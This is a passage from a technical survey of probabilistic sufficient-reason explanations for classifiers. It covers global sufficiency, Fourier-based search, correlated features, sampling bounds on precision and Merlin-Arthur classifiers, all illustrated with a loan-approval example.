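Suppose f returns +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. The product f(x)f(z) is then 1 if the two decisions agree and −1 if they differ, so the probability of agreement is (1 + E[f(x)f(z)])/2, where E stands for the average. Once we fix the values on S, x and z are two separate draws from the same conditional distribution. The average of their product is therefore the square of E[f | x_S], the average decision among inputs with those values, and

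G(S) = (1 + E[ E[f | x_S]² ]) / 2.

For home ownership, the average decision is 1 among owners and −0.5 among non-owners. The squares of these averages are 1 and 0.25, their average is 0.625, and G is 0.813, as in the table.

This formula holds for every distribution. The two inputs are independent of each other given x_S because we draw them separately, but the features within each input can be correlated in any way.

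Adding a feature t splits each group of inputs that share the same values on S. The group's average decision is a weighted average of the averages in its parts, and the square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. For a yes-or-no feature, the group's contribution to G rises by

½ × p(1 − p) × (m1 − m0)²,

where p is the share of the group with t = 1, and m1 and m0 are the average decisions with t = 1 and t = 0. This is never negative, so G never falls. Bassan and colleagues prove the same for models with more than two classes and for continuous features.

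Fixing another feature can lower the precision for a single input, as we saw under the uniform distribution, but gains on other inputs offset the loss. If we already know an applicant is employed and also fix home ownership, precision drops from 0.75 to 0.5 for (1,1,0). It rises from 0.75 to 1 for employed home owners and from 0.25 to 0.5 for (1,0,0), so the average over employed applicants rises from 0.625 to 0.75.

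A set that fails a threshold δ on global sufficiency therefore has no subset that passes. If we try to delete each feature once, we end with a subset-minimal set at any threshold, provided we can compute G. (The pseudocode that Bassan and colleagues print stops as soon as one deletion would fail, which is too early. Their proof assumes that it stops when every deletion would fail.)

For a decision tree with independent features, we can compute G by summing over all pairs of paths that lead to the same decision. For each pair, we multiply the probability that an input's values on S fit both paths by the probabilities that the free features of x fit one path and those of z fit the other. A tree with 100 leaves has at most 10,000 such pairs. Arenas and colleagues showed that the corresponding task for a single decision is NP-hard when the threshold is part of the input, so averaging over inputs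 makes the problem easier for trees.

If D is the empirical distribution of a dataset, we can instead go through pairs of rows, for any model that runs quickly. Bassan and colleagues contrast this with a proof that subset-minimal explanations of single decisions are NP-hard to find for neural networks and tree ensembles, even when the dataset has only one row. However, the two results use different completions. In the hardness proof, the input is all ones and the only row is all zeros. No row matches the input on any feature, so the conditional probability in the definition of precision is undefined for every set except the empty one. The proof instead keeps the ones at the chosen features and copies zeros into the rest. The global algorithm never runs the model on such mixtures, so the contrast may be due to the mixtures and not to explaining all decisions instead of one.

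A model can have very many subset-minimal sets. In a majority vote over 21 yes-or-no features under the uniform distribution, all sets of 11 features have the same global sufficiency, and all sets of 10 have a lower one. With a threshold between the two values, each of the 352,716 sets of 11 features is subset-minimal. At δ = 1 there is only one subset-minimal set if every combination of values can occur, but there can be more if some combinations cannot. In the earlier copied-feature example, where f = x1 and x2 always equals x1, both {x1} and {x2} have a global sufficiency of 1.

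### What requires independence

Bassan and colleagues prove that G is also supermodular if the features are independent. This means that the increase in G from adding a feature never shrinks as the set it is added to grows. In the loan example, adding whether the applicant has a job increases G by 0.031 when the set is empty, 0.063 when it is {x3} and 0.125 when it is {x2, x3}.

The reason lies in the gain formula, which depends on m1 − m0, the effect of feature t on the average decision. While another feature i is free, this effect is an average over the values of i, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Fixing i separates these effects, and they no longer cancel because the formula squares them. Under independence, i has the same distribution for t = 1 and t = 0. If t and i are correlated, changing t also changes the distribution of i, so m1 − m0 includes part of the effect of i,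 which disappears once we fix i.

The copied feature is the extreme case. With 0 and 1 equally common, the values are:

| Fixed features | Global sufficiency |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 |

The values never fall, as the general proof requires, but adding x2 to the empty set raises the value by 1/2, while adding it to {x1} does not change the value. Supermodularity can fail even when x2 is not an exact copy of x1. In Bassan and colleagues' example, x1 and x2 agree in 70% of inputs. Adding x2 to the empty set raises the value by 0.08, and adding it to {x1} again changes nothing. With this model and two yes-or-no features, any correlation between the features breaks supermodularity.

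### What greedy search can guarantee

We can look for a smallest set with G ≥ δ by starting from the empty set and repeatedly adding the feature that raises G the most. Supermodularity makes this risky, because a feature may add little to G until the others are in the set. In the example from Blanc and colleagues, a model outputs 1 exactly when x1 and x2 differ. Under the uniform distribution, each feature alone leaves G at 1/2, while both together raise it to 1.

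Bassan and colleagues apply a known theorem about greedy search, which says that the set it finds is larger than the smallest one by a factor of at most the order of

1/(1 − κ) + ln(G of all features / lowest G of any single feature).

With two classes, G is always at least 1/2, so the logarithm is at most 0.7. What matters is the curvature κ, which compares a feature's gain when we add it first with its gain when we add it last:

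κ = 1 − the smallest ratio, over all features, of first gain to last gain.

The paper prints this ratio with the numerator and denominator swapped, which would keep the first term at or below 1 for every supermodular function, however strongly the features interact. In the loan example, the smallest ratio is 0.031/0.125 = 1/4, so κ is 0.75 and the first term is 4. For the model that checks whether x1 and x2 differ, both first gains are zero, so κ is 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. The proof is meant to exclude such cases by first removing every feature that never affects the output, on the grounds that the remaining features must have positive first gains. That step fails for this model, which uses both features even though their first gains are zero.

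The theorem also requires that the features be independent and that the distribution be that of a fixed dataset, and these conditions are hard to combine. If m yes-or-no features vary independently, all 2^m combinations occur, and each needs at least one row. A dataset of 1,000 rows therefore allows at most 9 varying features, and a million rows allow 19. There are also 2^m sets of varying features, so there are never more sets than rows. This means that where the theorem applies, we can try every set and find a smallest one exactly, without an approximation.

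Greedy search has a better guarantee for the reverse task, which is to find a small set of features that often changes the decision when we redraw those features and keep the rest fixed. The probability of a change is one minus the global sufficiency of the features we keep. Under independence, a feature adds no more to this probability when the set is larger, so a feature that adds nothing at first cannot add something later. The approximation factor then grows at most logarithmically with the number of rows, but the proof needs the same two conditions.

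### From features to waves

Koriche and Bounia also assume that features are independent, but they do not use a dataset. For a fixed k, they look for the set of at most k features with the highest global sufficiency. They criticise empirical distributions for covering a negligible part of the input space, so that an explanation fitted to them may miss interactions between features. For example, 10,000 rows with 60 yes-or-no features cover less than one in 100 trillion possible inputs. How much this matters depends on whether the model's behaviour on the other inputs matters. Their product distribution gives every input a positive probability, including inputs that cannot occur.

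Their method rewrites the model as a sum of simple functions, much as Fourier analysis writes a sound as a sum of pure tones. For a yes-or-no feature that equals 1 with probability p, the building block is

φ(x) = (x − p) / √(p(1 − p)),

which has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. At p = 0.5 it takes the values 1 and −1, and at p = 0.8 it takes the values 0.5 and −2, so rarer values count for more. For each set T of features, φ_T is the product of the blocks of its features, and for the empty set it is 1.

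If the features are independent, these products form an orthonormal basis. Each has an average square of 1, the average of φ_T × φ_U is 0 for any two different sets T and U, and every model is a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = the sum of c_T × φ_T(x) over all sets T, where c_T = E[f(x) φ_T(x)].

The squares of the coefficients c_T always add up to 1. Features with more than two values work the same way, but each needs several blocks.

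Under the uniform distribution, the loan rule's coefficient for {x3} is 3/4, and the other seven coefficients are each 1/4 or −1/4. The squares of all eight add up to 1 (9/16 + 7 × 1/16).

Now suppose we fix the features in S and average over the rest. Every φ_T that contains a free feature averages to 0, and the others keep their values. What remains is E[f | x_S], and the average of its square is the sum of the remaining squared coefficients. This sum is called the energy of f on S:

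G(S) = (1 + energy on S) / 2, where the energy is the sum of c_T² over all sets T inside S.

The subsets of {x1, x3} are the empty set, {x1}, {x3} and {x1, x3}. Their total energy is 1/16 + 1/16 + 9/16 + 1/16 = 0.75, which gives 0.875, as in the first table.

Supermodularity follows because adding a feature to S adds the squared coefficients of all the sets that consist of this feature and members of S. A larger S has more such sets, and no square is negative, so the gain from adding the feature never shrinks as S grows.

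### Finding the best set

With 60 yes-or-no features there are about 10^18 coefficients, far too many to compute. Koriche and Bounia find a nearly best set in three steps.

The search extends a method that Kushilevitz and Mansour published in 1993. That method divides the coefficients by whether their sets contain the first feature, estimates the energy of each group, and discards groups with too little. It then splits the remaining groups by the second feature, and so on. Since the total energy is 1, only a limited number of groups can remain at each stage, however many features there are.

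To estimate a group's energy, the algorithm draws two sets of values for the features it has already considered, combines each set with the same values for the remaining features, and runs the model on the two resulting inputs. It therefore needs to query the model on inputs it chooses, but it does not need access to the model's internals.

A feature's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients that involve it and at most k − 1 other features. The algorithm prunes every feature whose influence is below a cutoff. At most about 8k²/ε features remain, where ε is the loss of sufficiency the user accepts. This limit does not depend on the original number of features.

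In the selection step, the algorithm tries every set of at most k remaining features and returns the one with the highest energy. This takes no further queries, because the search has already estimated the coefficients.

A set of k yes-or-no features contains only 2^k coefficients, so missing the small ones changes its energy very little. Koriche and Bounia add up the possible losses from all three steps to prove that, with high probability, the result's global sufficiency is within ε of the best possible for its size. The running time grows very quickly with k but only polynomially with the number of features. The W[2]-hardness result mentioned earlier is evidence that no algorithm of this kind exists for finding the smallest explanation of a single decision.

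### Where correlation breaks the argument

The formula with E[f | x_S]² still holds when features are correlated, but it can no longer be expressed in terms of energy. In the copied-feature example, the blocks of x1 and x2 are equal on every possible input, and their product is always 1. Two different sets then have the same function, so the functions no longer form a basis.

The averaging step also fails, because fixing x2 completely determines the block of x1 instead of making it average to 0. The model consists only of the block of x1, so its energy on {x2} is 0 and the energy formula gives {x2} a global sufficiency of 1/2, while the true value is 1. If x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 instead of being an exact copy, the true value is 0.905 and the formula still gives 1/2.

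Pruning fails for the same reason. It would drop x2 for having no influence, even though x2 alone predicts every decision about real people. Finally, the search combines values that it drew separately, which can produce impossible inputs when features depend on each other.

### Experiments: a trap for greedy search

Koriche and Bounia compared their method with a greedy search that adds one feature at a time and stops when it has k features or when no other feature helps. One of their artificial models, the "Synergy Trap", outputs 1 if a distractor feature equals 1. Otherwise, it outputs 1 if an even number of certain hidden features equal 1, and −1 if the number is odd. All inputs are equally likely.

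The error, which is one minus global sufficiency, is 3/8 for the empty set and 1/4 for the distractor alone. With the distractor fixed, adding some but not all of the hidden features has no effect, because the last one still determines whether the number is even. Adding all of them brings the error to 0. Greedy search picks the distractor first, and then no single feature reduces the error. It stopped at an error of 1/4 in 28 of the 30 runs with at least two hidden features, while the new method found the full set in all 40 of its runs.

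The trap affects only searches that build a set up from nothing. If we start from all the features and delete them one at a time, dropping an irrelevant feature does not raise the error, while dropping the distractor or a hidden feature raises it to 1/4. Deletion therefore ends with exactly the right set. Koriche and Bounia did not include deletion in their comparison, although Bassan and colleagues had proposed it for finding subset-minimal sets.

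The real-data tests used neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8 to 20 yes-or-no features. The distribution was the product of each feature's frequencies in the data, with a small correction so that no value had probability zero.

| | New method | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a best set | 246 of 270 | 211 of 270 |
| Largest excess error in any run | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Cases (dataset and size) with the same answer in every run | 45 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
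| Time for five features | 4 to 41 minutes | under a second |

The new method is more reliable and consistent, but greedy search was never more than 0.018 worse. Strong hidden interactions like those in the trap seem to be rare in these datasets. The clearest exception was tic-tac-toe, where greedy search found the best set in 21 of 30 runs and the new method found it in all 30.

These tests provide little evidence about the theorem. They used ε = 0.35, and with two classes the error of any set is at most 0.5, so the theorem permits any answer if the best set has an error of 0.15 or more. This was the case for five of the nine datasets at k = 3. The tests also used only 1/100 of the samples the proof requires. Even so, a run with 20 features and k = 5 took about 35 billion queries to the model.

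With at most 20 features, brute force can also find the best set, which is how the team knew the right answers. The method would be more useful for larger models, but Koriche and Bounia report that a run takes several hours with about 60 features. At that size, the energy is spread so thinly that pruning removes every feature, and the guarantee holds only because ε is larger than any possible gain from an explanation.

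### An explanation with impossible people

The best three features for COMPAS, which include both "age > 31" and "age category = less than 25", have an error of 0.138. Koriche and Bounia conclude that the network's predictions depend mainly on age and the number of prior offences. That may well be true, but the error is calculated partly on impossible inputs, such as people who are both over 31 and under 25.

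The cutoff of 31 is the median age, so roughly half the people are older. If a fifth are under 25, the product distribution gives about 10% of its weight to people who are both over 31 and under 25. The network never saw such a person in training, but its decisions about them count towards the score as much as its decisions about any other 10% of the distribution.

Assuming independence may also affect which features are chosen. Being over 31 determines the value of the second age feature, so the feature adds no information about real people in that group. Under the product distribution, it is as uncertain for them as for everyone else, so fixing it can appear to explain decisions in a group where it never varies. If the score counted only real combinations, another feature might be chosen instead, but the published results do not show whether one would.

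### Fourier analysis on a Bayesian network

Heidari and Khardon (2025), in *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations*, repair the basis for correlated yes-or-no features. They describe the distribution as a Bayesian network and adjust each building block to the feature's parents:

φ_v(x) = (x_v − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of feature v given the values of its parents. The block measures how surprising a value is once we know the parents. In the correlated loan population, 98% of employed applicants and 8% of the others have a payslip. If employment is the parent, having a payslip gives a block value of 0.14 for an employed applicant and 3.4 for an unemployed one.

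Products of these blocks form an orthonormal basis for any Bayesian network in which no feature is completely determined by its parents. Two different products average to 0 when multiplied together because of the last feature, in the network's order, that appears in only one of them. Any later blocks appear in both products, so they are squared and average to 1 given their parents. The block for that last feature then averages to 0 given its parents, which makes the whole average 0.

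Heidari and Khardon also extend the search for large coefficients to these networks. They draw features in the network's order, parents first, and redraw only the later ones. Every input they query therefore follows the distribution, and they avoid computing the probability of a parent given its children, which can be very hard.

What the new basis loses is the link between a coefficient and the features the model uses. Suppose a model approves everyone with a payslip and nobody else. In the correlated loan population, its coefficients are:

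| Set | Coefficient | Square |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.360 |
| x1 (job) | 0.72 | 0.518 |
| x2 (payslip) | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| x1, x2 | −0.11 | 0.011 |

The largest coefficient is for employment, which the model ignores. The energy formula gives the correct global sufficiency for {x1}, 0.939. For {x2}, it gives 0.735, but the true value is 1 because the payslip determines every decision.

The formula is correct whenever S contains the parents of all its features, because every block outside S then still averages to 0. If we considered only such sets, no explanation could include the payslip without the job. The restriction would also depend on how we draw the network. The same two-feature distribution can also be drawn with the payslip as the parent, which would allow {x2} by itself and rule out {x1} by itself.

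For other sets, E[f | x_S] can depend on coefficients outside S, and the search may miss a great many small ones. Heidari and Khardon limit this problem for simple rules when each feature has at most one parent and the parent changes the feature's probability by less than 0.5. They show that without this condition, the absolute values of the coefficients can add up to an exponentially large number, even for a rule that depends on a single feature. The loan population does not meet the condition, because employment changes the probability of a payslip by 0.9. Heidari and Khardon study how to learn logical rules from examples and queries, and do not study explanations.

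Some of the task is already feasible when features are correlated. If we can draw a second applicant who matches the first on S, as naive Bayes models and probabilistic circuits allow, we can estimate G(S) for any single set. Deleting features one at a time then gives an approximately subset-minimal set, because adding features to S never lowers G under any distribution. Finding the best set of five features out of 60 would mean comparing about 5.5 million sets, and neither paper offers a safe way to rule out most of them when the features are correlated.

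## Completions from samples, data rows and learned models

We chose the probabilities in the loan examples ourselves. To explain a real model, someone has to produce the completions, usually by altering the input, finding matching rows in a dataset or sampling from a learned distribution.

### Altering the input

Anchors looks for a rule that keeps the decision the same on at least 95% of altered copies of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, alter each type of input differently:

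- In a text, they keep the words in the rule and replace others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar words.
- In an image, they keep some patches and lay another image over the rest.
- In a table, they keep the values in the rule and copy all the others from a random row of a validation dataset.

Copying the free features from a random row ignores their correlations with the fixed features. In the correlated loan population described earlier, this lowers the precision of employment alone from 0.99 to 0.9. Anchors would therefore add the payslip to the explanation, even though employment alone is precise enough for real applicants.

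In one example, an image classifier still recognised a beagle in altered images that showed parts of the dog underwater, in the sky or on a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues call such images quite unrealistic and warn against using them to compare explanations across images.

The rules for tables were nevertheless precise on real data. The team tested three models on each of three datasets, measuring precision on held-out rows that matched the rules. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and was at least 95% in seven of the nine cases. Ignoring some correlations seems to have done little harm on these datasets, although an average can hide individual rules that fail more often. On the handwritten digits discussed earlier, by contrast, Anchors fell well short of its target.

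### How many completions to draw

If we draw n completions independently, the share that keep the decision is an estimate of the precision. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr(the estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the number of draws needed for 95% confidence.

| Margin of error ε | Completions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 |
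| 0.02 | 4,612 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |

These numbers do not depend on the model, the distribution or the number of features. They are conservative because they cover the worst case, a precision of one half. If the true precision is about 0.95, roughly 460 draws are enough for a margin of 0.02.

A search needs more draws because it tests many sets, and the highest estimate may be high only by chance. To keep the risk that any of 1,000 estimates is off by more than 0.02 at 5%, we need about 13,200 draws for each set.

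Anchors extends each candidate rule by one condition at a time. To limit sampling, it repeatedly draws completions for the rules closest to the cutoff between those it will keep and those it will drop, since these are the hardest to tell apart. It stops this sampling when the precision of the rules it keeps is probably within 0.1 of the best available. To decide whether to accept a rule, it continues sampling until it can place the precision above or below 0.95 with high confidence. Among the rules that pass, it returns the one that applies to the most inputs.

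Drawing more samples reduces only the random error in the estimated precision. If the completions come from the wrong distribution, the estimate converges to the precision under that distribution, which may differ from the precision under the correct one.

### When the data run out

Matching rows avoid this problem because they are real inputs, so their free features have the right correlations with the fixed ones. But there may be very few of them. Fixing an independent, evenly split yes-or-no feature halves the number of matches, so fixing ten such features leaves about ten of 10,000 rows.

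The last column gives the 95% lower confidence bound on precision when every matching row other than the original gets the same decision as the original.

| Fixed features | Matching rows | Precision is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 313 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 78 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 39 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 13 | 1 | 0.05 |

To support a precision of 0.95 with 95% confidence, we need at least 59 matching rows, even if none is an exception. Unusual inputs run out of matches after fewer features are fixed. In a dataset of 10,000 rows with independent features, fixing four features leaves about one match if each observed value occurs in 10% of rows, while fixing ten still leaves about 3,500 if each occurs in 90%.

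Once only the original row is left, the precision is 1 by default, which can mislead a search that deletes features one at a time. Suppose a model has 21 independent, evenly split binary features and returns the value of the last one. The search tests each deletion on 10,000 rows, starting with the last feature. That deletion lowers the precision only if some row matches the original on the other 20 features and differs on the last. The chance that the dataset contains such a row is about 0.5%, so the search nearly always deletes the only feature the model uses. It then returns an explanation made up entirely of features the model ignores. Of the 184,756 possible sets of ten ignored features, about 1,400 on average have a precision of 1 on the data.

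A simple precaution is to leave the original row out of the count, so that a set with no other matches has no estimated precision instead of a perfect one. For images, this would rule out most useful explanations. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that in complex data, a feature large enough to indicate the class will probably not appear twice in the same dataset.

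### Explanations that contradict each other

At δ = 1, a real sufficient reason passes a test on the rows of any dataset, but an insufficient set may also pass if the rows that would refute it are missing. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with the rule "(f1 and f2) or (f3 and f4)" and a sample of six of the 16 possible inputs. For the input with four ones, f1 = 1 passes by itself because the sample has no row with f1 = 1 and f2 = 0.

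These tests are popular because they require little computation. Checking a set against 10,000 rows with 20 features takes at most 200,000 comparisons, however complicated the model is. Bassan and colleagues use a fixed dataset because approximating the true distribution is often infeasible, but their guarantees apply only to that dataset.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method based on a sample can always meet three requirements at once:

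- Every row gets an explanation.
- No explanation contains a feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary.
- Explanations of different decisions never fit the same input.

An example with three rows proves this. Suppose a model assigns (0,1) to class A, (1,0) to class B and (0,0) to class C. The only explanation of the first decision that has no unnecessary feature is f2 = 1, and the only such explanation of the second is f1 = 1. The input (1,1) fits both explanations, so they imply that it belongs to both A and B.

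Amgoud and colleagues would give up the second requirement by accepting unnecessary features, because people may have a legal right to an explanation and it should not be wrong. They tried two ways of doing this on a dataset of 101 animals with 16 features. Without the third requirement, "gives milk" explains why an antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" explains why a crow is a bird. An imaginary animal that gives milk and has feathers would then fit the explanations for both classes.

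Their first method keeps only explanations that cannot conflict with any other explanation supported by the data. For the antelope, it returns an explanation with 14 of the 16 features. The second method builds a decision tree that agrees with the model on every row, then explains the tree over all possible inputs. The antelope's explanation is again "gives milk", and the crow's becomes "gives no milk and has feathers".

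The second result is much easier to read, but the lack of contradictions does not make it correct. The tree and the model may disagree on every input outside the dataset, and another tree that fits the same rows could give different explanations.

### How far a learned distribution can mislead

A learned distribution can supply completions even when no data row matches. But a circuit like the one Wang and colleagues used gives exact probabilities only for the distribution it encodes, which they assume describes the data accurately.

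We can calculate how much an inaccurate distribution matters. Let η be the total variation distance between the true and learned distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. Let a and d be the true probabilities of the completions of S that agree and disagree with the decision, and let a′ and d′ be the learned ones. If q = a′/(a′ + d′) is the learned precision, then

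true precision − q = [(1 − q)(a − a′) + q(d′ − d)] / (a + d).

Both a − a′ and d′ − d lie between −η and η. The numerator is a weighted average of the two, so it lies in the same range. The denominator is the true probability of the fixed values, which gives

error in precision ≤ η / Pr(z_S = x_S).

A simpler argument bounds the errors in a and a + d separately and gives 2η / Pr(z_S = x_S), which is valid but twice as large as necessary. The smaller bound, η / Pr(z_S = x_S), is exact in the worst case, when the learned distribution moves probability η from completions that agree to completions that disagree.

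For the correlated loan population and η = 0.01, the bound gives these values:

| Fixed values | Share of applicants | Largest error in precision |
|---|---|---|
| job | 0.8 | 0.0125 |
| no job | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| job, no payslip | 0.016 | 0.625 |

The true precision of "job, no payslip" as an explanation of a refusal is 0.5, because half of the applicants with these values own a home. A learned distribution that is off by 0.01 could give an estimate anywhere from 0 to 1. Precision estimates are therefore least reliable for rare combinations of values, whether they come from learned distributions or matching rows. With ten evenly split features fixed, the learned distribution's error η would have to be below 0.00002 to guarantee that the estimated precision is off by at most 0.02.

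η is usually unknown. Testing on held-out data can show that one learned distribution fits better than another, but not how far either is from the true distribution. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues knew of no way to bound the quality of the generative models used to fill in missing parts of an image.

They also describe an error that such tests could easily miss. Suppose a classifier recognises ships only by the water around them. If we keep the ship and use a generative model to fill in the rest, it adds water, because ships in its training data are always on water. The classifier then answers correctly, and the ship appears to explain the decision. If both models learned from the same images, they may share this bias. Training the generative model on different images would help only if those images include ships out of the water.

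### Using a range of distributions

We can examine explanations under all plausible distributions instead of trusting one. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) do this for Shapley values in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*. They still assume that features are independent but allow each feature's frequency to lie anywhere in an interval.

In one of their examples, a model accepts an input if at most one of its three features equals 1, and the input being explained is (0,0,0). The first two features each equal 1 in half of inputs. If the third feature equals 1 in three quarters of inputs, it has the highest score, 0.25 compared with 0.19 for each of the others. If it equals 1 in a quarter of inputs, it has the lowest score, 0.08 compared with 0.15 for each of the others.

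A Shapley value changes linearly with each frequency when the others stay fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur where every frequency is at one end of its interval. Eight features give 256 combinations to check, and each extra feature doubles that number. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a Shapley value can reach a given number is NP-complete even for decision trees.

They tested a decision tree on California housing data with 20,640 rows, estimating the frequencies from five random samples. Even when each sample contained 12.8% of the data, for 10 of 20 inputs the full ranking of features depended on the choice of distribution. With samples of 6.4%, the top three features depended on that choice for four inputs.

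Precision under a product distribution is also linear in each frequency, so the same method works. In the loan example, the precision of employment alone is p3 + (1 − p3) × p2, where p2 is the share of applicants with a payslip and p3 is the share with a home. If p2 is between 0.75 and 0.85 and p3 is between 0.4 and 0.6, the precision is between 0.85 and 0.94. Employment alone passes at δ = 0.9 with the central estimates of p2 = 0.8 and p3 = 0.5, but not throughout the range.

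However, this range does not account for mistakes about correlation. Even if the frequencies are exactly 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, employment alone can have a precision as low as 0.75 in a correlated population, as shown earlier. Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to expect independence in the housing data and suggest adding domain constraints as a next step.

### Replacing the distribution with an opponent

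Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues train a new classifier, called Arthur, that receives only part of each input, which avoids the need to model the distribution. A program called Merlin selects a part that should lead Arthur to the correct class, and another, called Morgana, selects a part that should lead it to the wrong one. Arthur is not given the name of the program that chose the part and may answer "don't know".

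Merlin and Arthur could develop a code if Morgana were absent. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could select the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right, although neither part indicates the class by itself. Morgana breaks this code by selecting the sky in a picture of a boat, which Arthur would then classify as an island.

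We can measure both programs' success on test data. Let e_c be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails to give the correct class from Merlin's part, and e_s the share on which Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class, using the worse of the two classes for each. If the classes are equally common, then

average precision ≥ 1 − e_c − r·e_s / (1 − e_c + r·e_s).

Here precision is the probability that a random real input containing the selected part has the same true class. We can compute the bound without drawing any completions, but we need to know r.

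The number r is large if Morgana is much worse than Merlin at finding persuasive parts, or if the data have a particular kind of correlation. In the following example of such correlation, r is 6. One class has six pictures with a different fish in each, plus one picture with six different fruits. The other class has six pictures with one of those fruits in each, plus one picture with all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so each has a precision of only 0.5. But if Arthur takes a fish to mean the first class and a fruit to mean the second, he is wrong only on the two pictures with six objects.

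If both error rates are 5%, the bound guarantees an average precision of 0.90 for r = 1, 0.71 for r = 6 and 0.44 for r = 20. Nobody can yet calculate r for a complex dataset, so Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues assume that it is small. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound, which supports the assumption for those data. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on this method and still assumes that the correlation is limited.

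The guarantee covers average precision, but it also limits how many inputs get a poor explanation. If the average precision is 0.99, at least 90% of inputs get an explanation with a precision of 0.9 or more. A bank could use the method to build a new model that explains its decisions, but not to explain the model it already has.

### What to report with an explanation

A precision is hard to interpret without knowing where the completions came from. For the loan approval, a useful report could contain the following:

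| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanation and threshold | employment alone, δ = 0.95 |
| Distribution | the bank's applicants, with conditional completions |
| Source | a distribution learned from last year's applications |
| Estimated precision | 0.99 |
| Sampling error | at most 0.02 with 95% confidence, from 4,612 draws |
| Share of applicants who match | 80% |

The reader can use the share of matching applicants to judge how much an error in the learned distribution would affect the precision. If η is at most 0.01, the precision could be wrong by up to another 0.0125. Subtracting both errors from 0.99 leaves 0.9575, which is still above the threshold. The report should present the value of η as an assumption unless someone can check it.

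If the completions are rows of a dataset, the report should give the number of matching rows, excluding the original, instead of the number of draws. If they are altered inputs, the report should describe how the program chose the new values, because "95% precision" for a photograph of a dog may have been measured on pictures of a dog underwater.
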